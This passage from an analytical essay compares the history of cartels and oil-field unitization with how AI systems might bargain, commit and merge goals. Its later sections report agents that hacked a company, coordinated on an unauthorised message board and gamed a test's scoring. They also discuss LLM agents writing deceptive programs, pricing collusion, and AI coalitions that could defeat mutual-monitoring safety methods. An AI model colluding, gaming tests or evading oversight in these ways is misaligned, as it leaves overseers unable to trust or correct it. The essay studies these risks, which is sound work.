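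The price of rubber fell by 35% in the agreement's first year, and by January 1983 the manager had bought 273,000 tonnes. He bought more, mostly in 1985, and held about 357,000 tonnes by the end of that year. The price then recovered, and he sold the entire stock between September 1987 and March 1989.

Luck also helped the rubber agreement survive. McFadden reports that the rubber organisation nearly went bankrupt in 1985 before a bad harvest raised prices. The tin default had worsened its position by making banks unwilling to lend against stocks of rubber. The automatic price reductions probably helped little, since the reference price had fallen only 4% by then, from 210 to 201.66 Malaysian/Singapore cents a kilogram. The large cash contributions and a floor closer to the market price were probably more important.

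Exporting countries disliked how closely the agreement followed the market. In 1995 the reference price was still below its 1980 level, and some growers had abandoned their trees during the long periods of low prices. Exporters asked for substantially higher price ranges when members renegotiated the agreement in 1985, and asked for higher ranges again in 1994. Importers thought the agreement was working well and resisted major changes.

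The Asian financial crisis of 1997 brought this dispute to a head. The agreement measured prices in a mix of Malaysian and Singaporean currency, which lost value against the dollar. If a currency loses a third of its dollar value while the dollar price of rubber falls by 30%, the price in that currency rises by 5%. A manager following the local price would see no reason to buy, even though demand had collapsed. The World Bank writes that the system even caused the organisation to release rubber from its stock. Farmers Weekly's *Rubber producers seek price support* (1998) reports that the dollar price had fallen 30% in the year to August 1998, and that exporters complained devaluation had left the intervention price too low to help them.

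Thailand, which produced more than 30% of the world's natural rubber, was already considering leaving. The organisation's later purchases raised its stock from about 30,000 tonnes in July 1998 to 140,000 by October 1999. Prices still fell to a thirty-year low in 1999, and Thailand, Malaysia and Sri Lanka decided to withdraw. The remaining members ended the agreement on 13 October. Farmers Weekly's *Thai withdrawal ends rubber pact* (1999) attributes the breakdown to members that wanted the organisation to set prices instead of steadying them around the market trend. Exporters had been asking for higher price ranges since 1985, so the currency crisis explains when they left better than it explains why.

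## Agreements whose members could be held to them

Thailand, Malaysia and Sri Lanka could withdraw from the rubber agreement, and most private cartels could not go to court when a member broke its word. But in a few industries, members signed contracts that courts or governments would enforce. If secret cheating were the main obstacle to cooperation, such agreements should have been easy to reach and difficult to break.

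### The Ruhr coal syndicate

German courts treated cartel contracts as binding. In 1893 mine owners in the Ruhr formed the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate, a joint sales agency that had to buy and resell the coal its members produced. Before the First World War, it controlled 80% to 90% of the Ruhr's output and almost half of Germany's.

Peters (1989), in *Managing Competition in German Coal, 1893–1913*, found that the German coal syndicate lasted more than two decades without government support, despite cheating, competition from outside mines, and many members with different costs. He attributes its survival partly to an emphasis on control and stability, and partly to loopholes and mergers that gave members some freedom to pursue their own interests. A firm that wanted to sell more could buy a mine that already had a quota, instead of asking the other members to give up part of theirs.

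Members had to renegotiate quotas whenever the contract came up for renewal. After talks in 1903 they replaced the original contract with one that ran until the end of 1915 and divided the quotas differently. By November 1904 every large mine had signed except one private mine and those of the Prussian state. Courts could hold members to the contract but could not make the state sign it. According to the encyclopedia article *Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate*, the syndicate blocked the state's takeover of the Hibernia mining company in 1904, and the state retaliated by delaying approval of new exploration. The state mines joined in 1912 and left the next year.

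The syndicate nearly collapsed in 1915, when its contract was about to expire and its members' interests conflicted. The Colliery Guardian's *The German and Austrian Coal and Iron Trades* (1915) puts that year's coal quotas at 88.7 million tons, only 0.1% more than in 1914. One mine could therefore gain a much larger quota only if others accepted smaller ones. The government intervened by decree without first consulting the syndicate's leaders, and the owners began working on a fifteen-month interim agreement instead of a new five-year contract.

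The timing suggests that the contract had postponed the dispute over quotas until it expired. But the war had also intensified the conflict among members, so the near-collapse cannot be attributed to the renewal alone.

The 1910 potash law made quotas compulsory and involved the state directly in enforcing them. A mine bound by such a law cannot leave the agreement to get a better quota, but it can still argue for one. Compulsion may have worsened the cartel's old problem of investors opening mines to claim quotas, because a quota protected by law is a safer asset than one that could be lost in a price war.

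### Oil fields with many owners

American oil fields provide better evidence on negotiation because many groups of owners faced similar problems. Several firms often hold leases above one underground reservoir, and American law gives the oil to whoever pumps it out, so each firm has a reason to drill quickly and drain its neighbours' oil. The rush wastes money on unnecessary wells and releases the pressure that pushes oil to the surface, leaving some oil permanently trapped.

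The owners can avoid this by unitizing the field. They sign a contract that puts one firm in charge of production and divides the revenue and costs among them. The purpose is to recover more oil at lower cost, so a unitized field is not a cartel, but its owners also have to divide a joint gain. They have little opportunity to cheat by overpumping, because only one firm operates the wells.

Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied unitization in three states. They cite trade estimates that early unitization could increase recovery two to five times in fields where gas dissolved in the oil provides the pressure. Yet they found private negotiations usually failed. They read company records on seven Texas fields, none of which had been completely unitized. Negotiations over the Prentice field were delayed for nine years.

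When owners could not agree on a single unit, they sometimes formed several. The owners of the Slaughter field in west Texas formed 28. They drilled 427 water-injection wells along the boundaries to stop oil from moving between units. The wells cost about $360,000 each, or more than $150 million in total, and none of them was needed to produce oil.

The table gives the percentage of each state's oil that came from completely unitized fields.

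| Year | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1960 | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Texas's antitrust laws effectively prohibited unitization until 1949, so the state's zero in 1948 is not evidence of failed bargaining. But a quarter of a century later, four-fifths of Texan oil still came from fields without a complete agreement.

### Why the owners disagreed

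A unitization contract fixed each owner's share permanently, so an owner that accepted too small a share could not expect to correct the mistake. Once the unit began work, the operator closed some wells and used others to inject water or gas, which changed how oil moved underground. Nobody could then tell which lease a barrel had come from, or which lease would have produced it without the contract. Libecap and Wiggins found no unit that revised its shares based on later production.

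The owners also disagreed about what each lease was worth. Engineers could measure the rock only around each well, so they had to estimate what lay between wells, and their methods differed. In the Prentice talks, estimates of the rock's porosity, which affects how much oil it can hold, differed by 60% to 100%. Rivals also had little reason to trust each firm's private records of how it had managed its wells.

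Such differences can leave no deal that both sides would accept. One trade estimate put recovery at 44% of the oil in a completely unitized field and 39% in a field divided into several units. Suppose a field has two equal owners, and each is modestly optimistic, believing that its own lease would produce 57% of the oil recovered if they failed to agree. Each will then demand at least 22.2 of the 44 percentage points, so no division can satisfy both, even though unitizing would leave both better off.

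Optimism of this size could not prevent a deal that would double the field's output, but an owner may still refuse such a deal because it expects better terms later. Suppose an owner is offered 10% now but thinks that two more years of production will persuade the others to give it 12%. If the delay destroys a tenth of the field's value, that owner still gets 10.8% of the original value, while the other owners' share of the original value falls from 90% to about 79%.

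Libecap and Wiggins argue that small firms with a few productive leases were the most likely to hold out, because most of the damage fell on others. A large firm with leases across the field would bear more of the damage. Side payments could not easily solve the problem, since every owner had reason to claim that its lease was unusually good. The laboratory experiments in *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* also suggest that imperfect information affects how bargainers divide shares and can undermine these contracts.

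State rules gave small firms another reason to refuse to join a unit. Texas and Oklahoma limited production, but allowed small leases more wells and more output per acre than large ones. A unit that divided revenue by acreage would have ended this advantage. These firms refused partly to protect a subsidy, which has no exact counterpart in a private cartel.

*Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* (Mohan and Goorha, 2011) argues instead that unitization contracts are incomplete and can create new conflicts, so a unit may be worth no more than competitive drilling. In that case, owners may be right to refuse to sign. This argument is most plausible for fields such as Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, where the gas lies apart from the oil and owners have not shared all costs and output in the same proportions.

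Owners whose shares of costs and revenue differ have conflicting interests even after they sign. Suppose a new well costs 100 and produces oil worth 60. An owner with 10% of both costs and revenue would lose 4 and oppose it. An owner with 10% of the revenue but only 5% of the costs would gain 1 and support it, although the unit as a whole would lose 40.

But most of the refusals were probably unwise for the owners as a group. After Oklahoma forced the owners of the West Cement Medrano field into a unit, the field's output by 1951 was 70,000 barrels a day higher than it would otherwise have been, according to Libecap and Wiggins.

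### Early agreements and majority rule

Most of Wyoming's oil land belonged to the federal government, which encouraged firms to sign a contract to share revenue before they had found any oil. They usually signed within six months of identifying a promising area. Nobody yet knew which leases were valuable, so the firms could agree to divide revenue by acreage. As drilling proceeded, officials redrew the area that shared in the revenue to include only land with proven reserves, so owners of rich land did not have to share their revenue with owners of barren land.

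The government also rewarded firms for unitizing by extending their leases for the life of the unit and exempting them from a limit on how much land they could lease in one state. Federal leases were large, so there were fewer small owners to persuade. Any of these differences could help explain Wyoming's high figures.

The best evidence that timing mattered comes from older fields on federal land, where firms had drilled before they tried to unitize. These firms could get the same exemption from the acreage limit, but their talks were long and often failed, as in Texas. The Salt Creek field, Wyoming's largest, was discovered in 1917 but not unitized until 1939.

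Oklahoma allowed unitization only after a field had been developed, when the owners already knew a lot about their own leases. But from 1951, owners of 63% of the acreage could force the rest to join. Of 261 randomly sampled Oklahoma units, 134 lacked unanimous approval. Texas required every owner in a unit to consent. After adjusting for the size and age of the fields, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that Oklahoma's rules raised the unitized share of output by an average of 37 percentage points compared with Texas, and Wyoming's by 58. These estimates compare only three states, so they may also reflect other differences among the states.

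Unlike a contract, a majority rule binds owners who never accepted its terms. But someone must first create that power, and the owners who resisted private deals also lobbied against compulsion. Small producers in Texas blocked every bill for compulsory unitization between 1949 and 1975. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States*, argue that forcing owners into a unit does not always make them better off as a group.

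### Compensation and retaliation

Cartels that cannot use courts have to find other ways to hold members to their shares. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how several of these methods affected the risk of breakup in a sample of 81 convicted cartels. They separated breakups caused by the authorities from what they called "natural death", which included cheating, the growth of outsiders and a member's application for amnesty.

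About a third of the cartels had a compensation scheme, and in any given year their risk of natural death was 0.14 times that of otherwise similar cartels without one. About a fifth had retaliated against a member, and these cartels' risk was 4.11 times that of cartels that had not. If a cartel with neither feature had a 10% chance of breaking up in a year, the chance would be about 1.5% for one with a compensation scheme and 35% for one that had retaliated.

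Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 32 breakups. From the reported statistics, the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.6 for compensation schemes and from 1.2 to 14 for retaliation. When Levenstein and Suslow added a measure of industry concentration, which reduced the sample to 57 cartels, the ratio for retaliation fell to 2.47 and was no longer statistically significant. The ratio for compensation hardly changed.

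A compensation scheme removes much of the gain from overselling. The makers of vitamin A, like those of citric acid, settled up in goods at the end of the year, but a vitamin A maker that was ahead of its quota also had to slow its sales during the year. Because they settled in goods, the members did not have to agree on how much profit each had lost.

The estimated effect is so large that it probably reflects more than this mechanism. With a yearly risk of 10%, half of all cartels would break up within seven years, while at 1.5% it would take more than forty. Levenstein and Suslow point out that a scheme needs the cooperation of the firm that has sold too much, so the members of cartels that adopt one probably already trust each other unusually well.

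Retaliation may also be a symptom of trouble. Levenstein and Suslow argue that cartels that punish their members often disagree about the terms. In the pre-insulated pipe cartel, the producer Løgstør refused the terms proposed by ABB, the largest firm, and prices in major markets then fell by 20%. The members kept meeting, for a time in groups of two or three. Such a price war punishes a member for rejecting a deal, but the members still have to agree on terms after it ends.

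The data cannot show whether retaliation came before a cartel's decline or was part of it. Levenstein and Suslow recorded only whether a cartel had ever retaliated or had a compensation scheme, so a cartel that first retaliated in its last month is coded as retaliating throughout its life. This coding makes compensation schemes look more effective than they were, because a cartel that lasts longer has more time to adopt one. The same bias should make retaliation look more effective too, yet cartels that retaliated still had a higher risk of breaking up.

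A cartel's risk of natural death was also about 3.4 times as high when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. This fits the suggestion that debt made the American railways of the 1880s harder to deter from cheating.

None of the 81 cartels used a joint sales agency, which would have been too easy for the authorities to notice. Legal cartels were freer to use one. Before the Second World War, the American company Alcoa and a group of European producers sold aluminium in Japan through a single distributor, which almost eliminated competition between them there.

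Researchers can't easily tell from the lifespans of cartels how much a joint sales agency helps. If firms set up agencies mainly where they already distrust each other, cartels with agencies could break down sooner than those without, even if each agency made its cartel last longer than it would have otherwise. Researchers can adjust statistically for differences between industries that they have measured, but they seldom measure distrust.

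Andrew Dick's 1996 study of legal American export cartels, which Levenstein and Suslow summarise, found that the cartels were more likely to fail in downturns that firms could have expected, while unexpected changes in demand had no significant effect. This counts against the idea that cartels fail because members mistake weak demand for cheating, since an expected downturn should not confuse them. Members may instead have failed to agree on how to share the cut in sales. But an expected downturn also reduces the future profits that a member risks by cheating, so Dick's result does not rule out cheating as a cause.

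Comparing registered cartels in Finland and Austria could test more directly whether court enforcement helped cartels last, since Austrian agreements were legally binding while Finnish firms hardly ever sued each other. If similar cartels lasted equally long in both countries, enforcement probably made little difference. If the Austrian ones lasted longer, researchers would still have to check how long each agreement had taken to negotiate.

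### Longer contracts and harder negotiations

Enforcement probably helped agreements last. The coal syndicate survived for more than twenty years despite cheating by members, and owners of unitized oil fields seldom tried to force a renegotiation after signing. But in both cases the parties had already managed to agree, and the syndicate is a single, unusually successful cartel. Estimates for compensation schemes also suggest that they helped agreements last, but again the cause may have been the members' trust rather than the schemes.

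The evidence is stronger that enforcement does not settle the dispute over shares, since coal owners had to agree on quotas each time their contract expired and oil companies had to agree on theirs before they could begin. It is less certain that enforcement moved the conflict to these negotiations, because members of unenforceable cartels also fought when their agreements ran out, as the American bromine producers did in 1891. The best evidence that it did comes from the oil fields, where owners who could never renegotiate their shares had more reason to hold out for good ones.

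Federal units eased this problem by binding their members to a rule for adjusting each member's share as they learned more. But firms signed readily only before they knew which rule would favour them.

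## What this implies for AI systems dividing gains

Cartel members and oil companies relied on courts, customs officers or each other to enforce their promises. AI systems might need none of these. Researchers have proposed several commitment devices for them, meaning anything that makes breaking a promise impossible or too costly to be worthwhile. AI systems could read each other's code, run programs that cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, or merge their separate goals into one. The history of cartels gives a reason to doubt that such devices would be enough:

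1. Secret cheating ended only a minority of well-organised human agreements.
2. The proposed devices mainly prevent cheating.
3. They do not decide how to divide the gains, stop new AI systems from arriving or foresee shocks.

If these claims are right, AI systems that could keep any promise might still disagree about their shares, and might never reach some agreements.

### What the cartel record leaves out

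The low count for cheating comes from cartels that left good records, and cheating was much more common among the few convicted cartels that collapsed without the authorities' intervention. But even an accurate count would be a poor measure of the value of preventing cheating, because it would leave out the cost of policing and the agreements firms never made.

Suppose firms have 100 chances to cooperate but pass up 40 because they could not police an agreement. Of the 60 agreements they make, cheating ends 5 and disputes over shares end 20, so 35 last. A device that prevented all cheating would make all 100 agreements possible. If share disputes still ended a third of them, about 67 would last. Almost twice as many agreements would survive, even though share disputes would cause every collapse instead of four-fifths of them.

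The record therefore supports only the claim that AI systems would still dispute their shares after commitment devices had stopped them from cheating. It does not show that the devices would be of little use.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard account of how programs could bind themselves in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), although *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points to earlier discussions by McAfee in 1984 and Rubinstein in 1998. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

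Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player that switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither can gain by switching, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

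CliqueBot would defect against a program that differed from it by a single character. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program called DupocBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though their conditions for cooperating seem circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

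A program can also simulate the other program instead of searching for a proof. Each program skips the simulation with a small probability so that the two don't simulate each other forever. This method is easier to use on programs that are hard to interpret, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that it cannot sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's approach can.

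All these methods assume that a system can see the program that actually controls the other's behaviour. In practice, it may only be able to ask the other system questions, or know which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs learned about each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that cooperation increased with transparency. AI systems that cannot verify each other's code may therefore still have a cheating problem much like the one cartels had.

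### Many stable divisions

Parties that can prevent cheating still have to choose what to agree on. According to *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), results like Tennenholtz's show that commitments can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

Suppose the three producers in the earlier example each submit a program that specifies a division of the 45 units. Each program sells its producer's quota if the other two specify the same division, and otherwise sells the competitive amount of 22.5 units. Any division that gives each producer more than 11.25 units is then stable. The programs can therefore sustain any division in the bargaining range, but they do not determine which one.

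Programs can also make harsher threats. Suppose each program sells 45 units if the others name a different division. If two members name the same division and the third rejects it, those two sell 90 units between them, which pushes the price down to the third member's cost before it has sold anything. The third member cannot make a profit by holding out, so it would accept any quota above zero.

| What a program does if the others name a different division | Smallest quota a member would accept | Profit of each if all three name different divisions |
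|---|---|---|
| Sells 22.5 units | 11.25 | 506.25 |
| Sells 45 units | Just above 0 | −450 |

In the last case, the programs offer a total of 135 units, but buyers would take only 100 even if the goods were free. The price falls to zero, and each producer loses its production cost of 450. No producer cheated, because every program did what its owner had announced. Stronger commitments can therefore increase both the number of divisions the parties might argue over and the damage if they fail to agree.

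The producers could avoid this by talking before they submit their programs. Three identical producers would probably settle on equal quotas, but the choice is less obvious when the producers differ.

### Different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when AI systems follow different principles for choosing among deals that would benefit them all. In its simplest example, two players must choose the same plan or get nothing. One plan gives the first player 4 and the second player 1, while the other gives them 2 each.

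A player that wants the largest total prefers the first plan, which yields 5 instead of 4. A player that wants to help whoever is worst off prefers the second. A player that follows the mathematician John Nash's method, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, prefers to toss a coin between the plans. The players then expect 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either plan alone. All three principles treat the players impartially, yet two systems that follow different principles may end up with nothing.

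Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning algorithms, not language models, training the systems separately and then pairing them. The systems usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games with several reasonable divisions, they did somewhat worse when they followed the same principle and much worse when they followed different ones.

One algorithm also punished partners that it classified as having broken an agreement. In a coin-collecting game, it sometimes treated a partner's attempt to follow a different fairness principle as cheating, and retaliated. An observer who saw only the retaliation might also conclude that the partner had cheated, just as a historian can mistake a price war over quotas for punishment of cheating.

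A later version of the algorithm had a set of acceptable principles and could switch when its partner seemed to follow a different one. In the simple game, coordination then failed only when the two systems had no principle in common. But a system that would accept either of two principles ended up following the one its partner insisted on, so each side had a reason to be rigid. The experiments also assumed that the systems knew each other's rewards, whereas real negotiators often have reason to misstate theirs.

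### Making disagreement less costly

Parties who cannot agree on a division may still be able to limit the damage. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for this purpose in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes the situation so that, however the parties would have behaved without it, none ends up worse off and at least one ends up better off in some cases.

Whether a compromise benefits both sides can depend on how they would have acted without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether two people should receive $5 each or play Chicken, a game in which each can insist or yield and both suffer if both insist. If each expects the other to yield, both may prefer to play.

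Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how two such players could both gain without agreeing on who would have won.

| | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9 each | −2 each |
| One insists and the other yields | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both yield | 3 each | 4 each |

The improvement is possible because the second player has another option, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this option alone, since yielding always earns it more. But the option produces a total of 8, compared with 6 when at least one player yields, so the players can agree to use it and share the proceeds. For example, if the first player insists and the second yields, the first collects 8 and pays the second 3. If both insist, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash. Otherwise they act as if both had yielded.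 The draw gives each player an average of −2.

Each player's gains and losses from changing its choice are half as large as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that both will play the new game as they would have played the old one. A player that expects to win the contest can accept the agreement for the same reason as one that fears losing.

In a variant without the extra option, the players can avoid real clashes with the help of an outsider. They agree that if both insist, they will choose a harmless outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which still leaves each with −9. The outsider pays them in advance for the chance to collect the 24. If each player insists one time in six, both insist one time in 36, so that chance is worth two-thirds of a unit.

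These agreements make a dispute over shares less damaging but don't settle it, since the players still have to find out who will yield. They may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements available more often but tended to make choosing among them harder, because players could also use payments to shift gains from one to the other.

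Earlier papers explored other kinds of commitment. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that the parties can check afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that renegotiate automatically when their original demands would produce a wasteful outcome. The three producers' programs could, for example, replace the flooded market with ordinary competition. But a milder penalty for disagreement might encourage larger demands, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to keep the players' relative incentives unchanged.

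### Merging goals

Value merging is a proposal that goes further than a promise to cooperate: AI systems would replace their separate goals with one joint goal that gives each an agreed weight. Nobody would then have a reason to cheat, and the merged system would not need to renegotiate after a shock, because it could work out the best response under the same goal. If the members of the tin council had merged in this way, there would have been no separate producers to defend a high floor price.

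But the systems must first agree on the weights, and the weights alone do not determine the division. Suppose two systems merge and have 100 units of computing power to divide between their two goals. The benefit to each goal is the square root of the units it gets, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With equal weights, each goal gets 50 units. If the first goal has 60% of the weight, it gets 69 units.

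If the first system doubles the numbers it uses to measure its benefits, its goal receives 80 units even with equal weights. The systems therefore have to agree on how to compare their benefits as well as on the weights. If each additional unit were as valuable as the last, any weight above half would give the first goal everything. A small difference in the weights could then decide which goal gets everything, so each system would have a strong reason to hold out for a larger weight.

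A permanent merger also makes the first negotiation more important. Owners of oil fields had the same problem with contracts that fixed their shares for good. AI systems might avoid it by merging before they know which of them will be stronger, as firms on federal land in Wyoming did by signing before they had found oil. They could also agree on weights that change with later evidence. Either solution would make merging a better remedy for share disputes than a promise to obey quotas, but both require the systems to start negotiating early enough.

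### New systems and shifting power

AI systems may have little time to negotiate before a stronger one appears. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines more than fifty tests of AI models. GPT-4 led it for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

These figures overstate how often power shifted between companies. Epoch AI counts models rather than companies, so it recorded a change of lead in December 2024 when OpenAI's o1 overtook OpenAI's o1-mini. It also counts leads too small to be statistically significant. A system's bargaining power would depend on its access to computers, money and people as well as on test scores. Still, each new leader had made no promises to its predecessors, unless its developer had deliberately trained it to honour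 their promises.

Changes in power need not prevent an agreement between systems that can bind themselves to it. Suppose two systems can share 100 units, and whichever is ahead when they negotiate can expect 60. If both know that the second will soon overtake the first, they can give the second 60 now and avoid the losses from waiting. But if each expects to be ahead later, and waiting destroys a tenth of the gains, each expects 54 units from waiting. Together they would demand 108, so no fixed division of 100 can satisfy both.

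The AI systems could solve this by agreeing now that 60 units will go to whichever system is ahead on a certain date. Each would sign because it expects to be ahead. A program could carry out such terms automatically and include far more conditions than human negotiators would have time to discuss.

However, conditional terms need a measure that both sides accept. Epoch AI's index would be a poor choice, because new data can change old scores and some changes in the lead are within the margin of error. A developer could also train its system to do well on the chosen tests, much as investors opened German potash mines to claim quotas.

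Two merged AI systems can keep every promise to each other and still lose their advantage to a new one. They could offer newcomers a share, but each share would leave less for the others and might encourage developers to build more systems in the hope of getting one. They could also try to stop developers from training competitors, but this would require control over computer chips, data centres or the developers themselves, which ordinary commitment devices do not provide.

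### Experiments with language models

Language models can already read a simple program well enough to judge whether it will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, even with comments removed and descriptive names replaced.

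Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair completed ten runs of ten rounds. Both agents wrote a new program in every round, and from the second round on they could see their opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The first and third groups exploited the agents told not to deceive, but only moderately.

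The paper also includes simulations in which the more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could persist. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the type that pursued only a high score took over. So reading each other's code did not reliably lead to honest cooperation. The models used are fairly old, however. The July 2025 version of Kimi K2 scores about 140 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 161 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026. Newer models can probably read code better, but they may also be better at writing deceptive programs.

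In an earlier experiment without code-reading, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) found that strategies written by language models tended towards cooperation. But with some prompts, strategies written by GPT-4o could drift towards aggression, particularly if most agents were aggressive at the start.

These experiments mainly test whether agents exploit each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, so they have no obvious reason to argue over how to divide the gains. The results therefore cannot show how often agents would fail to agree on shares.

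Pricing experiments resemble cartels more closely. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a design in which two GPT-4 agents each set a price in each of 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices from the previous 100 periods and its own notes, but did not know how demand worked and could communicate only through prices.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patient language-model agents set prices about 22% above the competitive level in groups of two, 36% in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. The decline after three fits the theory that larger cartels are harder to sustain, but the theory does not explain why three agents charged more than two. Prices were lower when agents differed in patience. Language models also failed to sustain high prices with Q-learning agents, which use an older trial-and-error method,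 because those agents could not interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate.

That last case looks more like a failure to agree than a breach, since the two kinds of agent never established what they were supposed to do. The effect of patience is harder to classify, because an impatient agent has more reason to undercut a partner, but agents with different patience may also prefer different prices.

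High prices do not prove that AI agents had an agreement. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel exists only if the other sellers would respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. Agents may instead charge too much because they misunderstand the market. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to make one agent cut its price and watch how the others respond.

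*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms that could each sell two products. Each firm had a cost advantage in one of them. Without communicating, the agents each withdrew from the product in which the other had the advantage, a division of the market much like those in many Finnish cartels.

The difference in costs suggested an obvious division, so this was an easy case. A harder test would let language models make binding promises and offer them several divisions, each better for a different agent. Researchers could then record separately whether the agents reach a deal, how much they lose through delay, and whether anyone breaks the deal afterwards. If most agents settled quickly even with different models and goals, the comparison with cartels would be much weaker.

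### Copies with the same task

Copies of a single model may have little to divide. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how they worked together. About 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used an unauthorised message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

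A method of cheating is unusually easy to share, because one agent can use it without leaving less for the others. The agents still had to find it, and Duclaux and colleagues note that some ended their own runs to get information for others. This suggests those agents cared more about the common task than about their own results. It does not show how they would have divided something only one of them could have.

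Agents running on the same model can still have different goals. If two companies use copies of one model to negotiate a contract, every dollar one company saves is a dollar the other loses. The copies may share an idea of what is fair. Sharing one helped in the experiments by Stastny and colleagues but did not prevent every failure.

### Better and worse alternatives

In the three-producer example, a member's fallback is three-quarters of its cartel profit. An AI system's fallback could be much worse. If it expects that without a deal its developers will shut it down or a destructive conflict will follow, it may accept almost any share. When everyone's fallback is bad, the parties have more to argue over, but delay also hurts them more. In Fearon's example of two states holding out for different deals, the expected delay is one year when each side loses 5 per year of delay, about five weeks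 when it loses 50, and ten years when it loses 0.5.

A system could also have a very good fallback if it expected to get most of what it wants by acting alone, and it would then demand nearly everything. Two systems that both believed this could not reach an agreement, even if at least one of them had to be wrong.

Verified information could help AI systems agree on how to divide gains. A firm with low costs sometimes had to fight a price war to convince rivals that its costs were low, while an AI system might be able to open its code and records for inspection instead. Once strong systems could prove their strength, others would suspect that a system refusing inspection was weak, so all but the weakest would have a reason to allow inspection.

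Inspection would probably reveal a system's present abilities better than its future ones. Two systems could agree on how many computers each controls and still disagree about which will improve faster, as oil companies with the same field data disagreed about the rock between their wells. A system might also refuse inspection to avoid revealing the smallest share it would accept, or weaknesses that others could exploit in a conflict.

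### Coalitions and conflict

People would not always benefit if AI systems agreed. Duclaux and colleagues point out that some safety methods use AI systems to check each other's work, and that these methods would fail if the systems colluded. A dispute over how to divide the gains could make collusion less stable. A system that expected little from a coalition would lose little by reporting it, and human overseers could offer it a better alternative, much as competition authorities offer amnesty to cartel members who report their cartel.

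This protection would be weakest against copies of one model with the same goal, since they would have little to quarrel about. It would probably be stronger against a coalition of systems from different developers. Overseers should still not rely on it, because those systems might find a division they all accept.

Failed agreements could also harm people directly. If AI systems controlled factories, weapons or power grids, carrying out automatic threats like those in the flooded market could damage things people need, even if each system only meant to frighten the others into accepting its terms. Safe Pareto improvements could reduce that damage. But they could also make it safer for AI systems to try to form a coalition against their overseers, because failed negotiations would do less harm.
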